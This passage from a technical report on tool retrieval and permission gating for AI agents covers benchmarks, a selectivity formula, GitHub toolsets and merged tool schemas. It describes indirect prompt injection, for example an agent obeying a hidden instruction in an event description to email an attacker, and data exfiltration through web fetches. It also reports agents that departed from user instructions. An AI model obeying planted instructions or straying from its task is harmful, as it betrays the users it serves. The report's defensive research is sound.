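| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% | 69.7% |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% | 32.8% |

In this test, GPT-5-mini was much worse than GPT-5 at finding its own tools. A perfect search would have let GPT-5 complete about four more of the 175 tasks, and GPT-5-mini 28 more. On a score that gives credit for partly completed tasks, searching lowered the six models' results by an average of 8.4 points, from 2 for GPT-5 to 17 for GPT-5-mini.

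Agents that searched for narrow tools did better than agents that used the browser for every model except GPT-5-mini, and they cost about two dollars less per task on average. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid catch-all tools, but it doesn't test a closed list of tools, because the agents with searched tools could also run Python and shell commands.

GPT-5's result seems to contradict Zhang's. Its searches found only 59% of the hand-picked tools, yet it did almost as well as when it was given all of them. The hand-picked tools were one set that was enough for the job, and a catalogue this large often has several tools that do the same thing. GPT-5 could also write a script when it lacked a tool, and it kept trying new queries after a failure. Recall against a single reference set can therefore understate how well a search works.

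With hand-picked tools, GPT-5 still failed more than half of the tasks, and better retrieval wouldn't have prevented those failures. The same study included seven harder tasks in Microsoft's Azure cloud, such as repairing a broken application, and no model completed more than one. The models often assumed a common cause without checking it, or made only part of the repair.

Searching can also cause errors even when it finds the right tools. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with hand-picked tools but failed when it had to search. In a third of these failures, the agent departed from its instructions after finding a tool that seemed relevant. For example, when asked to send someone a direct message, it found a tool for posting to a channel and posted there instead, tagging the person. In about half, it found the correct tools but didn't follow every detail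 of the instructions. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when asked to delete all of them. The researchers suspect that the extra text and effort of searching distract the model, but they didn't test this.

Mo and colleagues blame retrieval more, calling it the dominant bottleneck because it caused nearly half of the failures they classified. Their agent could search repeatedly, and each search returned five tools. In one example, the agent had to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the search missed a suitable tool whose documentation described the task as extracting audio tracks.

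The classified failures all came from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, the two best of the 12 models. Together they failed about 48 of 190 attempts, so search errors caused roughly one attempt in eight to fail. Most of the other models completed between 30% and 50% of the tasks, and their failures may have had different causes. GPT-5 searched about as often as Claude Sonnet 4, nearly three times per task, but completed 53% of the tasks compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 79%.

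The exact success rates are uncertain because a language model judged success, and it agreed with human judges only about 80% of the time. The benchmark has no run with all 527 tools in context, so it shows which problems remain with retrieval in use but not how much accuracy retrieval recovers.

Returning five tools per search instead of one raised Claude Sonnet 4's task completion rate from 64% to 79%, but returning ten raised it no further. The model used fewer than three tools on a typical task and could search again, whereas a single search in ComplexMCP had to cover tasks that often took around ten successful calls. A developer can therefore return only a few tools per search if the agent can search repeatedly, but needs to return many more if the software searches only once.

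### Can near-perfect retrieval be no better than chance?

A search that returns many tools from a small catalogue will often include a useful one by luck. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) develop a measure based on this effect in *The 99% Success Paradox* and warn that catalogues of 50 to 500 tools are especially prone to it.

Suppose a catalogue has *N* tools, *R* of them are relevant to a request, and a search returns *k*. If the search picked tools at random, the chance of including at least one relevant tool would be

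P_chance = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With a single relevant tool, this is just *k* / *N*. The researchers then define the selectivity of a search, in bits, as

selectivity = log₂(P_observed / P_chance)

A search with 3 bits succeeds 2³ = 8 times as often as random picking, and one with 0 bits does no better than random. As a rule of thumb, when *k* × *R* / *N* reaches 3 to 5, random picking already succeeds 95% to 99% of the time, so even a perfect search can hardly beat it.

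The demonstration uses 11,314 messages from online newsgroups. Any message from the same newsgroup as the query counted as relevant, so each query had about 572 relevant messages. Two search methods that returned 100 messages per query found at least one relevant message practically every time, but 100 messages picked at random would also include one practically every time.

The arithmetic is right, but tool searches rarely come close to these conditions. For a catalogue of 100 tools, the formula gives the number a search must return before random picking has a 95% chance of including at least one relevant tool:

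| Relevant tools | Tools returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 25 |

The search system by Mudunuri and colleagues returned 3 of 121 tools and found at least one relevant tool for 97.1% of requests. Their figures suggest that a typical request had about three relevant tools, in which case picking three tools at random would succeed only 7% of the time. With ten tools returned, the search succeeded for 98.6% of requests, while random picking would succeed for 23%.

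The argument also doesn't fit tasks that need several tools, because it uses the hit rate to measure success. Suppose a ComplexMCP task needs ten different tools. A random selection of 30 of the 315 tools would include at least one of the ten 64% of the time, and a selection of 60 would do so 88% of the time. By this measure, even a perfect search loses most of its already small advantage over chance when it returns 60 tools instead of 30. Yet the agents' success roughly doubled with that increase. They needed all ten tools, and a random selection of 60 has less than a one in ten million chance of including them all.

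Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter rule for success changes the result, and they give a formula for requiring several relevant items. Their argument is still a useful warning about hit rate. A 99% hit rate shows very little if the search returns 50 of 200 tools, so a developer should ask the vendor for completeness instead.

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, some of the same researchers later used selectivity to decide how many tools to show for each request. They trained a small program with a reward that falls as the list gets longer. It worked well with keyword search on the 370 leaderboard functions, showing about 7 tools on average and including the right one 90.3% of the time, almost as often as a fixed list of 50.

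With the more accurate MiniLM search, the program cut the list too far. It showed an average of 1.4 tools and included the right one for 85.0% of requests, whereas a fixed list of five included it for 97.5%. Shorter lists make the model's choice easier. In the paper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from lists of varying length and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. But if those rates apply to lists that contain the right tool, and also hold for this catalogue, the model would choose the right tool for 79% of requests with the shorter lists (0.850 × 0.931) and 85% with lists of five (0.975 × 0.871).

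## How else can a closed list stay usable?

A developer can limit each task to a few approved tools, switch whole groups of tools on and off, or merge related tools into one. Rewriting the tool descriptions doesn't shorten the list but makes it easier to choose from. Some of these methods restrict what the agent may do, while others only reduce what the model has to read.

### Seeing a tool and being allowed to use it

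If the shop defers `refund_order`, the model can still call it after a search, and the gate accepts the same refunds as before. Retrieval saves tokens but doesn't reduce the agent's authority. Someone who could trick the agent into paying a refund could also trick it into searching for the refund tool first.

A model can also see tools that it doesn't have permission to use. GitHub announced in January 2026 that its MCP server hides tools that a user's classic access token doesn't permit. This filtering doesn't work with the newer fine-grained tokens. GitHub (2026) warns in the server's documentation that tools for Copilot Spaces, one of its products, may still appear when such a token can't use them. The model may then waste a call, but it still can't access data that the token doesn't permit.

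Retrieval restricts the agent only if the gate refuses every tool outside a set approved for the task. For the broken mug, that set might be `get_order` and `refund_order`. The gate would then refuse `update_address`, even though it is on the shop's list, so a hidden instruction to redirect a parcel would fail.

This makes a bad search more harmful. An agent that lacks a tool can normally search again, but under a task-limited gate it gets a refusal, even if the customer did ask for the parcel to go elsewhere. Even the best searches in Zhang's comparison missed a needed tool in two thirds of the requests on AppWorld, so a gate that allowed only the tools they found would have blocked most of the work. The shop's staff would soon complain, and the quickest fix would be to approve `run_sql` for every task, which would stop the refusals but also remove the restriction.

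If the shop let the agent add tools to its own approved set by searching, the set would restrict nothing. Something other than the agent has to finalize the set before the agent reads any text that an attacker could have written.

### Planning the tools from the request

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested a gate of this kind. It is meant to stop *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. It works in two steps:

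1. Before the agent starts, GPT-5.2 reads the user's request and the catalogue's tool names, parameter names and one-line descriptions. It writes a plan of the tools the request plausibly needs, any argument values that the request settles, and any necessary order of steps.
2. While the agent works, ordinary code compares each call with the plan. It blocks tools that are missing from the plan or out of order, and flags calls whose arguments don't fit.

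In one example, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, and the agent follows it by calling `send_email`. The code blocks the call because the plan doesn't include that tool.

Shavit tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in office software, chat, travel and banking, with planted instructions. He replayed logged runs of GPT-4o from May 2024 and worked out which calls the gate would have stopped, without running the agent again. The table covers 76 tasks that were held out while the gate was developed. An attack counts as successful if the gate would have missed its first harmful call.

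| What the gate enforces | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Planned tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Planned tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| The full plan, including order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Planned tools and arguments, with lookups always allowed | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

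Shavit concludes that the plan removes about 93% of attack success, and that at least 15% of ordinary tasks need a tool the plan omits. These figures describe different trade-offs. The 93% comes from enforcing the full plan, which flagged or blocked something in 40% of ordinary tasks. It also uses a stricter count, in which the gate has to catch an attack's first call, even if that call is a harmless lookup. By that count, enforcing only the list of tools removed 78% of attack success.

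The 15% is the share of logged runs in which the agent used a tool outside the plan. Some of those calls may have been unnecessary, since the agent failed a third of the ordinary tasks. On the other hand, AgentDojo's catalogues have only 11 to 28 tools, and the average plan included four of them. A model planning from 200 similar tools would probably leave out more of the ones it needs.

Always allowing lookups nearly halved the number of blocked tasks. It let no more attacks through, because an attack usually does its damage when the agent writes or sends something. Shavit hand-picked 44 of the benchmark's 69 tools to always allow. The tool for fetching web pages had to stay restricted, because a web address can carry stolen data out. When Shavit exempted it too, the success rate of attacks against the full plan rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. The shop could likewise require a plan for `refund_order`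 but always allow `get_order`, as long as the gate still checks that the order belongs to the customer.

Shavit also had GPT-5.2 review flagged calls without seeing any tool results, so that hidden instructions in those results couldn't reach it. With lookups allowed and order ignored, it approved 7 of 28 flagged calls from ordinary tasks and none of 226 harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

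AgentDojo has a simpler defence that did nearly as well. A model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the agent sees only those. With this filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without it. These figures come from complete runs, in which an agent that lacks one tool can try another way to finish. Shavit's replay counts a task as failed once the gate blocks a call, so it probably overstates how disruptive the gate would be. It also counts an attack as over once it is blocked, although many models try a different tool after an error.

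The more serious problem is that the results come from an older agent. Shavit ran a small live test of the same attack with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The hidden instructions reached it in all 20 runs, and it followed them in none, so the gate had nothing to prevent. Shavit says the results describe protection for older, more easily misled agents. With only 20 runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 17%, and a better attack might work more often. But a developer who adds such a gate to a current agent accepts some refused tasks for a benefit that nobody has measured.

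### Switching groups of tools on and off

A coarser method is to divide the catalogue into named groups. The GitHub server's documentation lists 20 groups, called *toolsets*, for subjects such as issues (reports of bugs and other tasks), security alerts and notifications. In October 2025, GitHub reduced the server's defaults to the most-used groups. By the end of that month, it listed five defaults: the current user's details, repositories, issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and users.

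Users can add other groups of tools or pick individual ones. In December 2025, GitHub reported that loading only 3 to 10 of the most-used tools takes up 60% to 90% less context than loading the default groups. A read-only mode also leaves out every tool that changes something, even if the user has asked for it by name.

A tool group restricts the agent only if the agent can't enable it. If the user chooses the groups before the agent starts, the agent can't reach the others through this server. But Microsoft cites GitHub's dynamic tool discovery and the code editor VS Code as systems that let agents enable tools as needed. Groups that the agent can enable are another form of retrieval, with the same advantages and problems.

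*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* describes the VS Code version. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, had about 40 built-in tools. With the full list, it ignored explicit instructions and called tools it didn't need. GitHub kept 13 tools visible and put the rest into four groups that the model can open: notebooks, web interaction, workspace and testing. On coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replies to real users finished 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

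This is useful evidence that good models can lose a little accuracy with only 40 tools, though GitHub doesn't give results for each model or the number of runs. It is weaker evidence for closed lists, because the 13 core tools include terminal access, so Copilot could often run a command instead of opening a group. An agent without a terminal might gain less from the shorter list.

Opening a group also takes an extra request, loses the discount for cached input, and sometimes fails. In GitHub's example, a user asks Copilot to fix a bug and merge the result into another branch. The model would open groups for searching, documentation and local version control before it found the merge tool in GitHub's own group.

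To reduce these detours, GitHub now compares the user's request with embeddings of all the tools and loads the likeliest ones in advance. In its benchmarks, the model already had the tool it needed in view 94.5% of the time. The figure was 87.5% when a language model picked the tools and 69.0% with the fixed default list. (GitHub calls this an improvement of 27.5 points over the default, but the difference is 25.5.)

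GitHub automatically groups tools from connected MCP servers by embedding similarity. This helps a model find a tool, but it's a poor basis for permissions. `get_order` and `refund_order` would probably be in the same group, so a shop that approved the group for answering questions about orders would also be approving refunds. For permissions, it makes more sense to group tools by how much damage they can do.

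### Merging tools with a fixed list of operations

Suppose the shop has five tools for support tickets: one each to get, create, update, close and delete a ticket. It can replace them with a single tool:

```json
{
  "name": "ticket",
  "description": "Read or change a support ticket.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "operation": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["get", "create", "update", "close", "delete"]
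      },
      "ticket_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Required except for create."},
      "title": {"type": "string", "description": "Required for create and update."},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "description": "Required for close."}
    },
    "required": ["operation"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

An `enum` lists every permitted value, so the gate can still reject anything else. If the company with 200 narrow tools merged the tools for each of its 40 kinds of record, it would have 40 tools left. It would also save tokens, because arguments that several operations share need only one description.

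The gate can treat each value as it used to treat a tool name, but it now needs a separate rule for each:

| Operation | Arguments it needs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | `ticket_id` | The ticket belongs to the customer |
| `create` | `title`, and no `ticket_id` | None |
| `update` | `ticket_id` and `title` | The ticket belongs to the customer and is open |
| `close` | `ticket_id` and `reason` | The ticket belongs to the customer and is open |
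| `delete` | `ticket_id` | Always refuse |

With five separate tools, the schemas would have enforced the middle column. The merged schema can require only `operation`, because no other argument applies to every operation. It accepts a request to close a ticket without specifying which one, so the developer has to write the missing checks.

In October 2025, GitHub merged 13 of its server's tools for issues and code reviews into four, each with a field called `method`. Three months later it did the same for its project-planning tools and reported a reduction of about 23,000 tokens, or 50%. The new schemas have the same gap as the shop's. In `discussion_comment_write`, only `method` is formally required. According to the descriptions, adding a comment needs text and deleting one needs the comment's ID, but the schema accepts either call without them.

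A developer could close this gap by giving each operation its own nested object of arguments, but nested arguments may be harder for models to fill in. Microsoft cites a test by Composio, a company that hosts MCP servers, in which flattening the arguments improved tool calling by 47% over the baseline.

Merging also doesn't remove the choice between operations. A model that would have called `delete_ticket` instead of `close_ticket` can just as easily write `delete` instead of `close`. Selection accuracy will look better, because the model has named the right tool, but the call is still wrong. Comparing the share of entirely correct calls before and after merging would show whether it helped. GitHub claims that merging makes the model's reasoning clearer, but gives no measurements.

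Merged tools can also make permissions coarser. GitHub's server has some rules for individual values. One setting restricts content from people who can't change a repository, and it treats `issue_read:get` differently from `issue_read:get_comments`. But users can switch on only whole tools. mattdholloway (2026), in *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*, complained that "you either get all of issue_write or none of it" and proposed 20 single-purpose tools to replace the merged ones for users who want them. The `update` operation for issues would become seven tools, for the title, the labels and so on. GitHub had merged the issue tools only six months earlier. Another developer then changed the proposal so that a setting would switch between the merged and split versions.

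A shop can avoid some of this by merging only operations that require the same level of trust. GitHub mostly separates reading from writing, as in `issue_read` and `issue_write`, so its read-only mode still works. The shop could have one tool for reading tickets and one for changing them, and leave out `delete`.

All of this depends on the fixed list of values. If the developer had declared `operation` as an ordinary string, the model could write "close this and move the refund to her other order", and the gate would have nothing to compare it with. If the code behind the tool recognises only five words, the developer already has a fixed list and should put it in the schema. The tool is a catch-all if the code instead passes the text to an interpreter or another language model.

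Anthropic recommends a different kind of merging that needs no operation field. Instead of separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event, a developer can write `schedule_event`, which finds a free time and books it. The shop could write `refund_damaged_item`, which takes an order number and an item, looks up the price and refunds it. The model doesn't supply the amount, so it can't get it wrong, and the gate has less to check. But the tool handles only this one case, so the shop would need another tool to refund half the price for a small scratch.

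### Rewriting the descriptions

Better descriptions can raise accuracy without changing any tool's name or arguments, so the gate needs no new rules. JTPRO, a method from Ghoshal and colleagues, improves descriptions automatically. It runs an agent on a batch of example requests with known correct calls, then uses a language model to analyze the mistakes and edit both the agent's general instructions and the descriptions of the tools involved. JTPRO keeps an edit only if it helps on that batch and does at least as well as the best earlier version on a separate set of examples.

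In one case, an agent kept confusing `get_all_countries` with `get_countries_list`. JTPRO added a sentence to each description, reserving `get_countries_list` for questions about investing and `get_all_countries` for everything else. It also moves conventions that many tools share, such as date formats, into the general instructions, so the descriptions don't have to repeat them.

The table shows the share of entirely correct calls after this treatment, with the gain over the original text in brackets. The business tools are those in Oracle's synthetic catalogue, with four training examples per tool.

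| Model | 1,036 ToolACE tools | 124 business tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.6% (+5.5) | 66.8% (+20.3) |
| o3-mini | 64.5% (+13.2) | 82.7% (+15.3) |
| GPT-5 | 73.6% (+11.2) | 85.2% (+14.6) |

For GPT-5 on the business tools, selection accuracy rose by less than 3 points and argument accuracy by 9, so most of the improvement came from better arguments. The method helped less on requests that needed about three calls at once from a catalogue of 1,138 tools. GPT-5 gained 5 points there but still got only a third of the requests entirely right.

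Some of the gain comes from better general instructions rather than better tool descriptions. Ghoshal and colleagues also tested GEPA, an earlier method that improves only the general instructions. On the business tools, GEPA alone raised GPT-5's score by 10 of the 14.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 8 of the 20. A developer could try rewriting the general instructions first, because those changes are much less work to review than edits to dozens of tools.

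JTPRO also needs many labelled examples. For the business tools, it used 496 requests for training and another 496 for checking the edits, each with a known correct call. A company that has logged and reviewed its agent's work may have these, but a new shop won't. Ghoshal and colleagues didn't test tasks in which one call depends on the result of another. The training and test requests also came from the same datasets, so some of the new rules may describe how those datasets label their answers rather than what the tools do. Someone who knows the two country tools should check that the second is better for investors.

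Anthropic uses a less formal version of this process. Its developers run Claude on realistic tasks, paste the transcripts into Claude Code and ask it to improve the tools. Anthropic reports that the resulting Slack and Asana tools beat the versions its researchers wrote, on tasks held back from the process. It charts the results but doesn't discuss the size of the gains, and Claude could change the tools' code as well as their descriptions. Microsoft mentions another Anthropic result, in which an agent rewrote the descriptions of defective MCP servers and improved task completion time by 40%. That figure measures speed, and servers with decent descriptions would presumably benefit less.

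A shop can use this method even with servers that other people run. GitHub's server accepts a file of replacement descriptions, and for other servers the shop's host software can replace the text before it reaches the model. If the shop already keeps its own copy of every approved definition, it can put the improved descriptions there.
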